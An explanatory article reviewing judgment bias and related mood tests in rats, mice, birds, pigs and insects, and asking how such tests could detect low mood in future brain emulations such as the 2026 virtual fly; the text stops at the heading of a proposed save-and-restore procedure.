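# Judgment bias, anhedonia and learned-helplessness tests for negative mood in brain emulations

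## Mood, mood tests and brain emulation

Animal welfare scientists and psychiatric researchers use mood tests to detect lasting low mood in subjects that cannot describe it. Most of the subjects so far have been rats and mice. In a judgment bias test, an animal first learns that one cue predicts a better outcome and another predicts a worse one. The experimenter then presents an ambiguous cue that lies between the two and records which outcome the animal seems to expect. Tests for anhedonia measure whether an animal takes less pleasure in rewards or shows less interest in getting them. Learned-helplessness experiments expose an animal to harm it cannot control, and later record whether it fails to escape harm when it could.

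A brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's structure and activity closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Nobody has built one of a mouse or a human, and in 2026 people publicly disputed whether anyone had built one of a fly. If such software comes to exist, its makers will have reason to ask whether it is miserable, and existing animal tests are the obvious place to start. Nobody designed those tests for software, so claims about how an emulation would perform on them are for now inferences from biology.

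### Emotion, mood and pain

A rat that gets one mild shock through the cage floor jumps, freezes for a while, and is soon eating again. If the shocks come at unpredictable times for three weeks, the rat may start to respond differently to things unconnected with the shocks, such as a new sound, a sweet drink or another rat.

Both reactions involve an affective state, one that is good or bad for the subject, whether or not the subject consciously feels it. Valence is how positive or negative the state is. The fear after a single shock is an emotion, because it is brief and has an identifiable trigger. The slower change is a mood, a lasting affective state that builds up from many events and is not about any one of them.

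*Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* (Paul and Mendl, 2025) defines a reward as anything an animal will work to get, and a punisher as anything it will work to escape or prevent. Rewards, the absence of punishers, and cues that predict either of these produce positive states. Punishers, the absence of rewards, and the corresponding cues produce negative ones. Each event causes a short emotion-like state, and mood shifts as events accumulate. Researchers can apply these definitions to any animal that works for things, and the main advantage is that they can count the work. If a rat will press a lever forty times for a food pellet and five times for a drop of water, the counts are some evidence of how much the rat values each.

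Paul and Mendl draw the accumulation as a band with spikes on it. Each good or bad event briefly sends valence up or down, then leaves the background a little higher or lower than before. They add that mood may depend less on how good events are than on whether they turn out better or worse than the animal predicted, though their diagram doesn't show this. If so, a rat might gain little in mood from plentiful food that never varies, but a good deal from poor conditions that keep improving. Several groups have put the idea into equations, mostly with human data.

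Paul and Mendl suggest that mood works as a prior expectation formed from an animal's past experience. This expectation is useful when current evidence is unclear, because recent conditions often persist. A place rich in food tends to stay rich for a time, a place full of predators tends to stay dangerous, and a sick animal will go on being bad at catching prey. This account also explains why mood tests are possible. If mood alters responses to many things, an experimenter can look for it with a cue or a drink that had no part in causing it.

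Pain is distinct from mood. It usually has a location and a cause in the body as well as an unpleasant side, and Paul and Mendl count it, like hunger, among the states that have an affective component. Weeks of pain should lower mood, since each bout is another punishing event. But an animal can be in a low mood without being in pain, and an observer can learn little about its mood from a flinch or a limp. An engineer could presumably cut every pain signal from an emulation's virtual body and leave a low mood in place.

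Paul and Mendl's definition does not require that the animal feel anything. They reserve the word "feelings" for conscious experience and accept that some species may have none. Theories of consciousness differ on which species have it. In some, experience depends on a system in the cortex that brings together or monitors the brain's other processing, and their supporters generally doubt that most animals have experience like ours. In others, experience originates below the cortex and is found in a wide range of species. A mood test cannot decide between these theories. At best, a positive result in an emulation would reveal a state with the causes and effects of low mood, but not whether the emulation consciously suffered. Even applying the definition to such a state stretches it, because Paul and Mendl wrote about animals and assume that affective states rest on neural processes.

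### The missing ground truth

Psychologists can ask people how they feel. Self-report has well-known faults, but it gives researchers something to check other measures of mood against. A rat cannot report its mood, so researchers have nothing similar to check its test scores against.

Researchers get around this by working backwards. They pick a treatment that they have independent reason to think worsens or improves mood, apply it to some animals and not to others, and see whether the test scores separate. Paul and Mendl put the phrase "ground truth" in quotation marks and call it assumed. The reasons for the assumption come from several places:

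- Events that threatened the survival or reproduction of an animal's ancestors should produce negative states, and events that helped should produce positive ones.
- An animal's own choices show which of two conditions it prefers.
- Drugs that change mood in people may do the same in other species.

Any of these treatments can mislead. A long fast would make most people wretched, but male emperor penguins and polar bears fast as a normal part of their year and may well not suffer for it. Some drugs act quite differently in different species. Results are hardest to interpret when a test shows no effect, because the test may be insensitive to mood or the treatment may not have lowered the animals' mood, and researchers cannot tell which from that experiment alone. It helps if treatments that rest on different assumptions give results that agree. If an indicator moves the right way after a threat,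 a disliked cage and a drug, one shared mistake is a less likely explanation.

A test has construct validity if it measures the state that its users say it measures. Rats make ultrasonic calls at around 50 kilohertz during play and sex, but Paul and Mendl point out that they also make a flat version of the call during aggressive encounters. A count that includes both kinds of call therefore has poor construct validity as a measure of good mood.

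A test has predictive validity if its results predict something else that matters. In the forced swim test, an experimenter puts a mouse in a tank with no way out and times how long it floats without struggling. Many drugs that relieve depression in people shorten the floating, so the test can help to pick out candidate drugs, even if floating has nothing to do with despair. That might be enough for a drug company, but someone who wants to know whether an emulation is miserable needs a test with construct validity, meaning one that measures the mood it is supposed to measure.

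### Brain emulation in December 2026

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. Both reproduce a brain's outputs, but an emulation does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, while a simulation can use any means. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, its answer would probably be made up. The distinction matters particularly for mood because a program could imitate a depressed animal's behavior without any lasting state that causes it.

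They also list requirements for even a minimal emulation, including a complete and verified wiring diagram, connections that grow, change and disappear with experience, and several interacting systems of neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that alter how whole populations of neurons respond). Schons gives a similar list that includes hormones in *Building Brains on a Computer*, and concludes that no existing model has everything on it.

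| Brain | Neurons | Extent of the wiring map | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times over | Basic behaviors in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000; 166,700 with the nerve cord | Whole brain and nerve cord | Whole brain of simple model neurons; feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimeter of visual cortex, roughly 0.2 percent of the brain | Separate regions only |
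| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimeter of cortex | Full neuron count, with largely guessed wiring |

Brain mapping is much further along in flies than in mammals. On September 3, 2026, an international consortium published the wiring of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, which took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor to map, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026). It is the largest map of a whole brain so far, with 125 million connections according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). It is also the first to show a fly's brain connected through an intact neck to its nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord.

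The best-known attempt to turn a brain map into a running model came in March 2026, when the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the fly was built. Its brain is an earlier model by the neuroscientist Philip Shiu and colleagues, with about 140,000 neurons from a map of a female fly's brain. Each model neuron adds its inputs to a total that decays over time, and fires if the total crosses a threshold. The body is a separate model with 87 joints that runs in a physics simulator.

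Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, the brain model computes its response, and the program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body in a real fly. It translates that activity into instructions such as "turn" or "go forward". The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats. Eon's engineers chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. Controllers that had already learned to imitate a walking fly, not the brain model, move the legs.

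Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Neuroscientists objected at once. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus argued that any random network attached to that body in the same way might produce a walking fly. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, largely conceded the point, saying that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggesting "embodied model" as a better name. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* gives the example of a short script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk) that could replace the brain without changing the video much.

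Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tested this worry in *The digital sphinx*. They took the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, and fed signals from a virtual fly's body at random into the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They then trained a separate network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The result walked like a fly, and they call it biologically meaningless. Eon's method differs, since its links were largely selected by hand and the body already had the walking skill built in. But the lesson still applies, and it is a problem for mood tests because nearly all of them depend on watching behavior. A virtual mouse that stops swimming in a virtual tank may have given up, or its leg controller may have stopped receiving a signal. Researchers have to show that the brain model caused an emulation's behavior before they infer mood from it. Carboncopies Foundation's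 *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues for comparing internal activity with that of the living brain, and lists emotional valence among the things an upload should preserve.

The September map set off a second wave of demonstrations, in which hobbyists had fly brains play video games and trade cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reports that at least one person online worried about the torture of a virtual fly, and replies that these are not uploads and are not conscious. Andregg had been less sure about Eon's fly, saying in the announcement, "We don't know what its experience is - nobody does" (quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, 2026). Mineault's best-supported claim is that the map gives the number of connections between two neurons but omits how much current each connection passes, how long the signal takes, and the electrical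 properties of the cells.

Mice matter more here because researchers developed most mood tests on rodents. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That is hard to reconcile with the other estimates. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that checking the map by hand would cost $7 billion or more. Schons thinks newer methods could map the brain in about five years for $100 million, but that still covers only the map. Recording neural activity is further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current techniques can follow about a million neurons in a living mouse, around 1 percent of the brain, and they describe mouse emulation as a proof of concept.

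The nearest thing to a human brain emulation is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in Shanghai. According to Schons, the team ran 86 billion model neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, with wiring extrapolated from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, taking ten hours to simulate five minutes. At that rate, two weeks of stress in subjective time (time as it passes for the emulation) would take more than four and a half years.

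### Why the virtual fly cannot take a mood test

Eon Systems acknowledges that internal state, plasticity (change in the connections between neurons), learning and hormonal change are all "largely missing" from its emulated fly. Mood tests depend on nearly the same set of features.

A judgment bias test begins with days or weeks of training, in which the animal learns what each cue predicts. A subject that cannot learn cannot reach the stage where the ambiguous cue is presented. Plasticity also matters because mood can build up from events only if they leave a trace. In the virtual fly, connection strengths are fixed, so after a thousand punishments the model would respond to sugar exactly as it did before the first, apart from the effect of any activity still circulating.

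Zanichelli and colleagues describe how isolation makes real flies more aggressive and disturbs their sleep, and hunger changes even the temperature they prefer. Such changes depend partly on neuromodulators, but in Shiu's model the neurons that release dopamine and serotonin simply excite the neurons they connect to, as most of the model's other neurons do. Hormones make mammals harder still to emulate. Part of a mouse's response to stress passes through the adrenal glands, beside the kidneys, whose hormones act back on the brain. An emulation of the brain alone would need some substitute for that loop.

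A flat score from today's virtual fly would therefore not be evidence about its welfare, because the software has almost no way to store a mood. The new map of the male fly does not change this, although it includes the nerve cord, which should let modelers replace some of the ready-made walking software with neurons. A wiring diagram records how one animal's cells were connected at death. Researchers have to measure in living flies how those connections change with experience, and then add this to the model.

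Future emulations may well have the missing parts. Anyone who then proposes to give one a mood test will need to work out what the test measures, and how good the evidence is that it measures mood rather than appetite, memory or fatigue. They will also need to know what the emulation must have before its score means anything, such as a working gut, a stress hormone, the ability to learn or several weeks of subjective time. Finally, they will need to consider how much the test would harm the emulation. This varies enormously, from a harmless choice between water and sugar water to a harmful stay in a tank with no exit. Checking that a test works on an emulation can also do harm, because without a ground truth the only way to check is to do something that ought to make the emulation miserable and see whether the score changes.

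## The judgment bias test: from rats in unpredictable cages to null results in mice

Anxious and depressed people tend to interpret ambiguous events unfavorably. In 2004 Emma Harding, Elizabeth Paul and Michael Mendl looked for the same tendency in rats. According to *Cognitive bias in animal behavior science* (Nematipour, Bračić and Krohs, 2022), the rat experiment led to many others, on animals from pigs to bumblebees.

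Harding's group trained each rat in a box with a lever and a loudspeaker. After one tone, pressing the lever brought a food pellet. After another tone, an octave higher or lower, the rat had to leave the lever alone to avoid 30 seconds of loud white noise. Training continued until the rat responded correctly to both tones more often than chance three days in a row.

Some of the rats then moved into unpredictable housing. At random times, up to twice a day, something mildly unpleasant happened: the cage tilted, the bedding was damp, a strange rat appeared, or the lights came on at the wrong hour. The other rats lived as before. After nine days, the experimenters began to mix in three new tones, pitched between the two the rats knew. Neither food nor noise followed the new tones.

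Rats from the unpredictable cages were slower to press the lever after the food tone and the ambiguous tones closest to it. They also pressed somewhat less often, though this could easily have been chance (p = 0.1). They did not seem to expect the noise any more than the other rats did. The groups ate equally fast, drank similar amounts of sugar water and were about equally active, so loss of appetite and general sluggishness are unlikely to explain the slower presses. Going by the reported statistics, the experiment used only nine rats in all. Part of the difference also appeared at the food tone, which was not ambiguous.

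### When doing nothing counts as pessimism

Harding's version is a go/no-go task in which the rat acts to get the reward and holds still to avoid the punishment, so holding still after an ambiguous tone counts as pessimism. But a rat may also hold still because it is tired, missed the tone, or has learned that ambiguous tones never bring food.

In an active-choice task the animal has to respond to both cues, for example by pressing the left lever after one tone and the right lever after the other. A tired rat is slow on both levers, so the experimenter ignores speed and counts which lever it chose. The drawback is that training is slow. *Housing conditions affect rat responses to two types of ambiguity* (Parker, Paul and colleagues, 2014) reports that earlier active-choice tasks with a punishment took some rats up to 60 days to learn. Parker's team replaced the punishment with a smaller reward,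 so that one lever gave two pellets and the other gave one, and their rats needed about 27 daily sessions.

Parker's team worked in the same laboratory as Harding's and kept eight of its 16 rats in the same kind of unpredictable housing. But this time the undisturbed rats became more pessimistic, while the rats in the unpredictable cages barely changed their choices. Consistent with this, the disturbed rats moved around more in an open arena and kept less distance from a strange object.

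Parker and colleagues suggest that the disturbed rats had grown used to the disturbances by the time testing began on day 18, twice as far into the treatment as in Harding's study. They also suspect that an unchanging cage might itself be stressful. These explanations are plausible, but they came up with them after seeing the data. The test may have failed, or the disturbed rats may have been better off, even with damp bedding, than the rats in unchanging cages. The experiment can't show which, because there was no independent way to know the rats' mood.

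### What one choice can reveal

A simple model shows what a response to an ambiguous cue depends on. Suppose a rat hears an in-between tone and puts the probability of food, if it presses, at *p*. The food is worth *R* to the rat and the noise would cost it *P*. Doing nothing brings neither. Pressing is worthwhile on average if

*pR* > (1 − *p*)*P*, which is the same as *p* > *P* / (*R* + *P*).

If food and noise matter equally, the rat should press whenever *p* is above 0.5. If the noise matters twice as much as the food, the threshold rises to 0.67.

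Suppose a rat hears a tone, puts the chance of food at 0.6, weighs food and noise equally, and presses. A week later it hears the same tone and does not press. Two changes could explain this, and they would look the same to the experimenter. The noise may now bother the rat twice as much, which raises the threshold above 0.6, or the noise may bother it no more than before, but its estimate of the chance of food has dropped to 0.43.

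Adding more tones doesn't help. In terms of odds, the rule is to press if *p* / (1 − *p*) is greater than *P* / *R*. If mood works as a prior expectation, as Paul and Mendl suggest, the rat multiplies the odds based on the tone alone by its prior odds of something good. Halving the prior odds then has the same effect as doubling *P*, at every tone. (In the example, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.43.) To tell these two changes apart, experimenters have to measure separately how much the animal values the food and dislikes the noise, or fit models that use response times as well as choices. Harding's group checked the rats' appetite, but not how much they disliked the noise.

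This may not matter much for welfare, since a low mood could plausibly do both. Hunger is a worse problem because it can make a rat look optimistic. If a rat is hungry enough for food to be worth twice as much as avoiding the noise, the threshold falls to 0.33, and the rat will press at tones at which a well-fed rat would not. Parker's two-reward task is partly protected against this. If two pellets are worth twice as much as one, the rat should choose the two-pellet lever whenever *p* is above a third, and hunger that raises the value of both rewards in proportion does not change that threshold.

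Nematipour and colleagues call this a problem of credibility, meaning that an indicator of emotion can change when no emotion is involved. They think judgment bias has this problem as much as older measures do, since hunger or faster learning, for example, can change it. They do find one advantage over stress hormones, which rise with both fear and excitement, whereas judgment bias should move in opposite directions for the two. The test is therefore better at telling good states from bad ones than at showing that the animal is in an emotional state at all.

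### How large the effect is

*Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals* (Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues, 2020) combined 459 results from 71 studies of 22 species. In each study, experimenters gave some animals better conditions than others, for example by adding toys to their cages or by stressing the other group. The effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between the group averages divided by the spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias* (Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2020) did the same for drugs that alter mood in people, using 557 results from 20 articles.

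| Results included | Average effect (*g*) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse conditions, all cues | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Middle cue only | 0.29 | −0.05 to 0.63 |
| Active-choice tasks | 0.43 | 0.15 to 0.71 |
| Go/no-go tasks | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.30 |
| Large reward against small reward | 0.49 | 0.14 to 0.84 |
| Reward against nothing | 0.05 | −0.19 to 0.30 |
| One cue per comparison, picked for its large effect | 0.61 | 0.12 to 1.10 |
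| Drugs, all results | 0.24 | −0.05 to 0.53 |
| Drugs, without those acting on the adrenergic system | 0.40 | 0.06 to 0.74 |

Animals in better conditions respond more optimistically on average, but the effect is small. If scores follow a bell curve, an animal picked at random from the better conditions will respond more optimistically than one picked from the worse conditions about 56 percent of the time. A difference this small may be enough to compare two kinds of housing across many animals, but it is close to useless for deciding whether one particular animal is in a low mood.

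The results also vary a great deal. Lagisz and colleagues attribute 76 percent of the variation to heterogeneity, meaning differences that chance sampling does not explain. Sex and the types of task, cue and reward together account for only about 7 percent of the variation. Active-choice tasks seem to work better than go/no-go tasks, which fits the worry about animals that do nothing. But only 14 of the studies used active-choice tasks, and the difference is not quite statistically significant. The average effect was 0.37 in males and 0.10 in females, and nobody has established why.

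Lagisz and colleagues also report the figure of 0.61, and use it to describe the effect as ranging from small to large. For each comparison between two groups, they kept only the cue with the largest difference in that comparison's overall direction. This inflates the average. Suppose the true difference is 0.2 at all five cues, and chance makes the measurements −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Their average is still 0.2, but the selected cue gives 0.6. When Lagisz and colleagues selected the largest difference in either direction, the average fell to 0.38, with an interval that included zero.

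They selected cues because an animal may hardly distinguish some in-between cues from the trained ones. Mood can't affect the response much at those cues, so averaging over all of them dilutes any effect. Using the middle cue partly avoids the problems of both selecting and averaging, since experimenters choose it in advance. The effect at that cue is 0.29, with an interval that includes zero when the analysis accounts for how closely the species are related and excludes zero when it doesn't. A fair estimate of the real effect is probably between 0.2 and 0.3.

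The drug results, which test predictive validity, are weaker than the abstract of Neville's paper suggests. Across all the results, the drugs had no statistically significant effect on bias. Taken together, the studies of reboxetine, an antidepressant, and clonidine, which doctors sometimes use for anxiety, found that animals became more pessimistic, the opposite of the expected effect. Both drugs act on the adrenergic system, which uses adrenaline and noradrenaline. When Neville and colleagues removed the three studies of these drugs, the average effect rose to 0.40.

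They had reasonable grounds for doing so. The animals had received single doses, noradrenaline rises during short-term stress, and both drugs can cause depression and anxiety as side effects. But the researchers openly say they made the decision after seeing that these drugs did not fit the pattern. Drugs that should worsen mood had clearly larger effects than drugs that should improve it, which is encouraging if the main aim is to detect misery. Neville and colleagues also warn that a drug might shift an animal's choices without changing its mood. Three quarters of their results came from rats and none from mice.

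### Two tests on the same strain of mice

If anyone emulates a mammal's brain in the next few decades, it will probably be a mouse's, but the evidence for the judgment bias test is especially thin in mice. Lagisz and colleagues found only three mouse studies, with an average effect of 0.27 and an interval from −0.64 to 1.18.

Siewert, Bierbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of enrichment removal on cognitive judgement bias of mice*, ran two different tests in parallel. They bought 96 female mice of a common laboratory strain and housed them in pairs. One mouse in each pair learned a task, and its companion was only weighed and handled every day. Twenty-four mice learned a touchscreen task, in which a bar at the bottom or top of the screen indicated which of two crosses to touch. Another 24 learned a tunnel task, in which the length of the tunnel they had just run through, 12 or 50 centimeters,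 indicated which of two holes to poke. The reward was diluted condensed milk, and one correct answer earned three times as much as the other. Some mice had the correct sides or tunnel lengths reversed, so that a preference for one side would not bias the results.

When a mouse had finished training, the experimenters either left its cage alone or took away the nesting material, paper towel, wooden stick and cardboard house, keeping a red plastic tunnel for the animal's welfare. Over the next five days the mice saw bars at in-between heights or ran through tunnels of in-between lengths.

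Forty-three mice provided usable data. In both tasks, the mice responded to the in-between cues as intended, choosing the large-reward side less often as the cue became less like the one for the large reward. But mice that had lost their furnishings were no more pessimistic than the others in either task. They were also no more anxious on the elevated plus maze, a raised platform with two walled arms and two open ones, where anxious mice stay mostly in the walled arms. Their droppings contained somewhat more stress-hormone breakdown products, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.09).

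Siewert and colleagues think the treatment may have been too weak. The mice still had a tunnel to hide in, and their cages had never been richly furnished, whereas earlier experiments that found an effect used more elaborate furnishings and sometimes changed them regularly. The plus maze also showed no effect, which supports this explanation. They also consider that daily training may have masked the effect of the cage, and that they had too few animals.

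The last point deserves more weight than they give it. Each task compared 10 to 12 mice with about as many others, and a simple comparison of that size reliably detects only a very large difference, of about 1.2. An experiment needs about 400 animals in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. The null result therefore rules out a large effect of losing furnishings, but not a typical one. Siewert and colleagues know of only one mouse study that has detected an effect of any mood treatment on judgment bias, an experiment by Resasco and colleagues with 16 mice and a smell-based task. It found a large effect of furnishings, 1.08, but this result is also doubtful because, with so few mice, only a large estimated effect can reach significance.

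Training did have a clear effect. Trained mice from both tasks spent less time on the open arms of the plus maze than their companions, and entered them less often. The companions lived in the same cages, on the same reduced rations, with the same daily handling, so the training or testing itself must have made the difference. It had probably changed the affective state that the tasks were meant to measure. Siewert and colleagues suggest that the trained mice had come to expect milk when someone took them out of the cage, and got a maze instead. If so, the maze measured a brief disappointment more than a lasting mood.

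*Mood As Cumulative Expectation Mismatch* (Raoult, Moser and Gygax, 2017) reviewed 162 judgment bias tests and scored whether the mood treatment and the testing procedure had each given the subjects something better or worse than they expected. Surprises in the treatment poorly predicted whether an experiment would produce the expected result. Surprises during testing could weaken that result or even reverse it. This is hard to explain if mood builds up from such surprises, unless surprises in the test box affect mood more than those in the home cage.

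### Pessimistic flies

*Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, a review from September 2026, lists only three invertebrates tested for judgment bias: honeybees, bumblebees and fruit flies. In *State-dependent judgement bias in Drosophila* (2018), Deakin, Mendl and colleagues trained flies to associate one odor with sugar and another with electric shock. They then shook some of the flies and offered them a choice between plain air and an equal mixture of the two odors. The shaken flies approached the mixture less often than unshaken flies did. Bees become warier of ambiguous cues after a simulated predator attack and keener on them after an unexpected reward. According to *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (2025), the second effect depends on dopamine, which is also involved in reward in mammals.

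These results may mean that insects have something like mood, or the test may respond to much simpler things. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (2023) offers a simpler explanation. A trained animal's response rises or falls along a curve as a cue becomes more or less like the one it learned. If stress shifts the curve along the range of cues, the response to the middle cue changes, whether or not the animal expects anything worse. Changes in attention or motivation could also explain the results. The 2025 review argues that motivation is itself a mental state, and that experiments designed to separate these explanations still favored a bias like the one emotion produces. *Physically stressed bees expect less reward* (2024) used an active-choice test, which at least answers the objection that stressed bees are simply less active.

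The fly result is harder to interpret than it first appears. In the data that Lagisz and colleagues collected, the single fly study shows an even bigger difference at one of the two trained odors, where the shaken flies were more optimistic. A general negative mood should not make flies more optimistic, so shaking may have disturbed what they had learned or how well they could smell.

These experiments hardly test mood, because a shake or a surprise drop of sugar is a single event and the experimenters tested the insects soon afterwards. A short program could also pass the test. If it used a running average of recent rewards to predict what an unfamiliar cue meant, its predictions would become pessimistic after a run of poor rewards. Someone who defines mood purely by what it does might accept that as a crude mood, while others will take it as proof that the test is too easy to pass. In *Shared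 feelings?*, Mendl (2026) discusses evidence that such states can pass from one bumblebee to another, and treats it as positive evidence on a question that is still open.

### Training an emulation

Going by the animal work, an emulation would need to be able to learn, to tell neighboring cues apart well enough for an in-between cue to be ambiguous, and to keep wanting the reward throughout training.

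Under the decision rule, an emulation with no appetite should never press, because *R* is zero and the threshold is 1. Engineers would notice because it would never finish training. A hunger signal set too high is more dangerous, because the emulation learns the task but presses at almost every ambiguous tone, so it looks optimistic whatever its mood. A virtual noise that doesn't bother it enough has the same effect. A two-reward task is safer against both problems, and it also has the largest average effect in animals, though that average comes from few studies.

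Training an emulation could also be slow. Parker's rats needed at least 27 days to learn their task, which would take almost nine years at 1/120 of real speed, the rate of the Fudan simulation. A well-chosen task can be much quicker to learn. In *The influence of regularly changing enrichment on the cognitive judgement bias*, Groneberg, Hoppe and colleagues (2025) taught rats to tell coarse sandpaper from fine in about ten days, and Siewert's mice learned the tunnel task far sooner than the touchscreen task. Emulations might also learn faster from cues that suit the species, though sandpaper would work only if the virtual body's whiskers and paws could feel its texture.

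An emulation's score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of similar subjects, or with the same emulation's scores under other conditions. Nobody knows what score is neutral, so Lagisz and colleagues call conditions only "relatively better" or "relatively worse". If an emulation chooses the large-reward lever after 40 percent of ambiguous tones, that figure alone doesn't show that it is miserable. The small effects found in animals suggest that even comparisons will often mislead.

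Some versions of the test are nearly harmless, unlike a tank of water or inescapable shocks. But Harding's task punished rats' mistakes with loud noise, and other versions use foot shocks. Even without punishment, the animals go hungry. Siewert and Groneberg both kept theirs at 90 to 95 percent of the weight they would have reached on unlimited food, so that they would work for the reward. An engineer could turn up an emulation's hunger signal instead of restricting its food, but this would probably feel just as bad, since the signal is presumably what makes hunger unpleasant. If emulated mice react to training as Siewert's mice did, the training will also make them more anxious.

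## Restoring a saved emulation so that ambiguous cues stay ambiguous

A cue stays ambiguous only until the subject learns what follows it. In most judgment bias tests, nothing follows an ambiguous cue. Experimenters withhold food so as not to teach the animal that one answer is correct. But an animal that has spent weeks getting food for correct answers soon notices when none comes. Once it has learned that ambiguous cues never bring food, it responds to them slowly or not at all, which looks just like pessimism. Roelofs, Boleij and colleagues (2016), in *Making Decisions under Ambiguity*, call this loss of ambiguity and review reports of it in starlings, sheep, pigs and dogs.

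An emulation could avoid the problem, because its operators could restore it to its state before it met its first ambiguous cue. The procedure below is an untried proposal based on what goes wrong in animal tests.

### How animals find out

In *Stereotyping starlings are more ‘pessimistic’* (2010), Brilot, Asher and Bateson trained eight starlings to look for mealworms under one of two lids. On a dark gray tile, one lid hid three worms, and on a white tile, the other lid hid one. Then, every day for three weeks, each bird also saw three tiles of in-between grays, with nothing under either lid. The birds spent the first and third weeks in cages with branches, bathwater and bark chippings, and the second week in bare cages.

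The starlings' choices did not change with their cages. If bare cages lower a starling's mood, the birds should have become more pessimistic in the second week and recovered in the third. They took longer to choose as the weeks went by, and in the third week two of them never made a choice when shown the middle gray. Brilot and colleagues concluded that the birds had learned that in-between grays never brought a reward, and that from the second week the test could no longer detect changes in mood.

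This led them to reconsider an older result. In *Performance on a categorisation task suggests that removal of environmental enrichment induces "pessimism"*, Bateson and Matheson (2007) had found that starlings flipped fewer ambiguous lids after moving from furnished cages to bare ones. But birds that moved the other way also flipped fewer in the second half of the experiment. Better housing should not make birds more pessimistic, whereas learning would reduce flipping in both groups. The drop in the second group was not statistically significant, so mood may still explain part of the original result, but the experiment is no longer good evidence that it does.

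The evidence from sheep is easier to interpret because the experimenters did nothing to change the animals' mood. Doyle, Vidal and colleagues (2010), in *The effect of repeated testing on judgement biases in sheep*, taught 15 sheep to expect feed at one location and a dog at another. Over three weeks of testing, the sheep approached the nine locations between those two less and less often.

Pigs can learn even faster that ambiguous cues go unrewarded. *Discrimination learning and judgment bias in low birth weight pigs* (Roelofs, Alferink and colleagues, 2019) used an active-choice task in which one tone meant four chocolate candies in one box and another meant a single candy in the other. Each of the four test sessions included three ambiguous tones. In the last two sessions, after only six unrewarded ambiguous trials, the pigs chose the four-candy box less often than before in response to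 two of the three ambiguous tones. They hardly ever refused to choose but switched to the one-candy box, probably because an empty box had usually meant a wrong choice during training. So even an active-choice task cannot distinguish pessimism from this kind of learned switch.

A control group helps if both groups learn at the same rate, but they may not. Mild stress can improve memory, so stressed animals may learn sooner that ambiguous cues are never rewarded, and seem more pessimistic than the controls for that reason alone. There is some evidence that general learning ability does not affect the scores. Roelofs, Murphy and colleagues (2017), in *Judgement bias in pigs is independent of performance in a spatial holeboard task*, analyzed three experiments and found that pigs' optimism was unrelated to how quickly they learned the tones or how well they remembered where food was hidden.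 But they did not compare stressed pigs with unstressed ones.

### Partial remedies

The most common remedy is partial reinforcement, in which experimenters also leave some of the trained trials unrewarded, so that a missing reward is less noticeable. Roelofs and colleagues recommend it in their 2016 review and list several studies that used it successfully. But it did not work for the starlings, even though a third of their daily trials went unrewarded by the end of training, or for the pigs, which got no candy on about one trained trial in five. It may also slow training. These pigs needed 25 to 30 sessions on average, compared with about 16 in an earlier experiment that rewarded every correct choice, though the experiments differed in other ways.

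Experimenters can also present very few ambiguous cues among many trained ones. In *A Screen-Peck Task for Investigating Cognitive Bias in Laying Hens*, each session had 34 trained cues and six ambiguous ones, and the hens showed no sign of learning about the ambiguous cues over six sessions. However, each animal then responds to few ambiguous cues, so chance has more influence on its score.

Another option is to give the animal the reward it expects for an ambiguous choice, such as four candies for going to the four-candy box. This avoids the disappointment, but the animal may learn that the optimistic answer is always rewarded. Hintze, Melotti and colleagues (2018), in *A cross-species judgement bias task*, combined this remedy with the previous one. Horses, rats and mice could approach an open box or skip to the next trial, and each session had 50 trained trials and three ambiguous ones.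 Approaching an ambiguous box always brought food, but the animals did not become more likely to approach over six sessions. Hintze and colleagues think the ratio of 50 to three matters most, since the hens, whose ambiguous cues went unrewarded, did not learn either. However, each animal made at most six choices for each ambiguous cue.

A long break between tests may not be enough to keep a cue ambiguous. In *Developing a feasible and sensitive judgement bias task in dairy cows*, Kremer, van Reenen and colleagues (2021) tested cows twice, two weeks apart. Cows that had learned to avoid an air puff were slower to approach the middle location the second time. The paper also describes work by other researchers, who taught calves the odds for every location, with the middle one bringing a reward half the time and a punishment half the time. Repeated testing can't make that cue less ambiguous,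 because the calves already know its odds. But the test then measures how a calf responds to known odds, which may differ from how it interprets an unclear cue.

Brilot and colleagues suggest showing each animal an ambiguous cue only once. This rules out learning from earlier ambiguous cues, but the experimenter gets only one response per animal.

### The save-and-restore procedure

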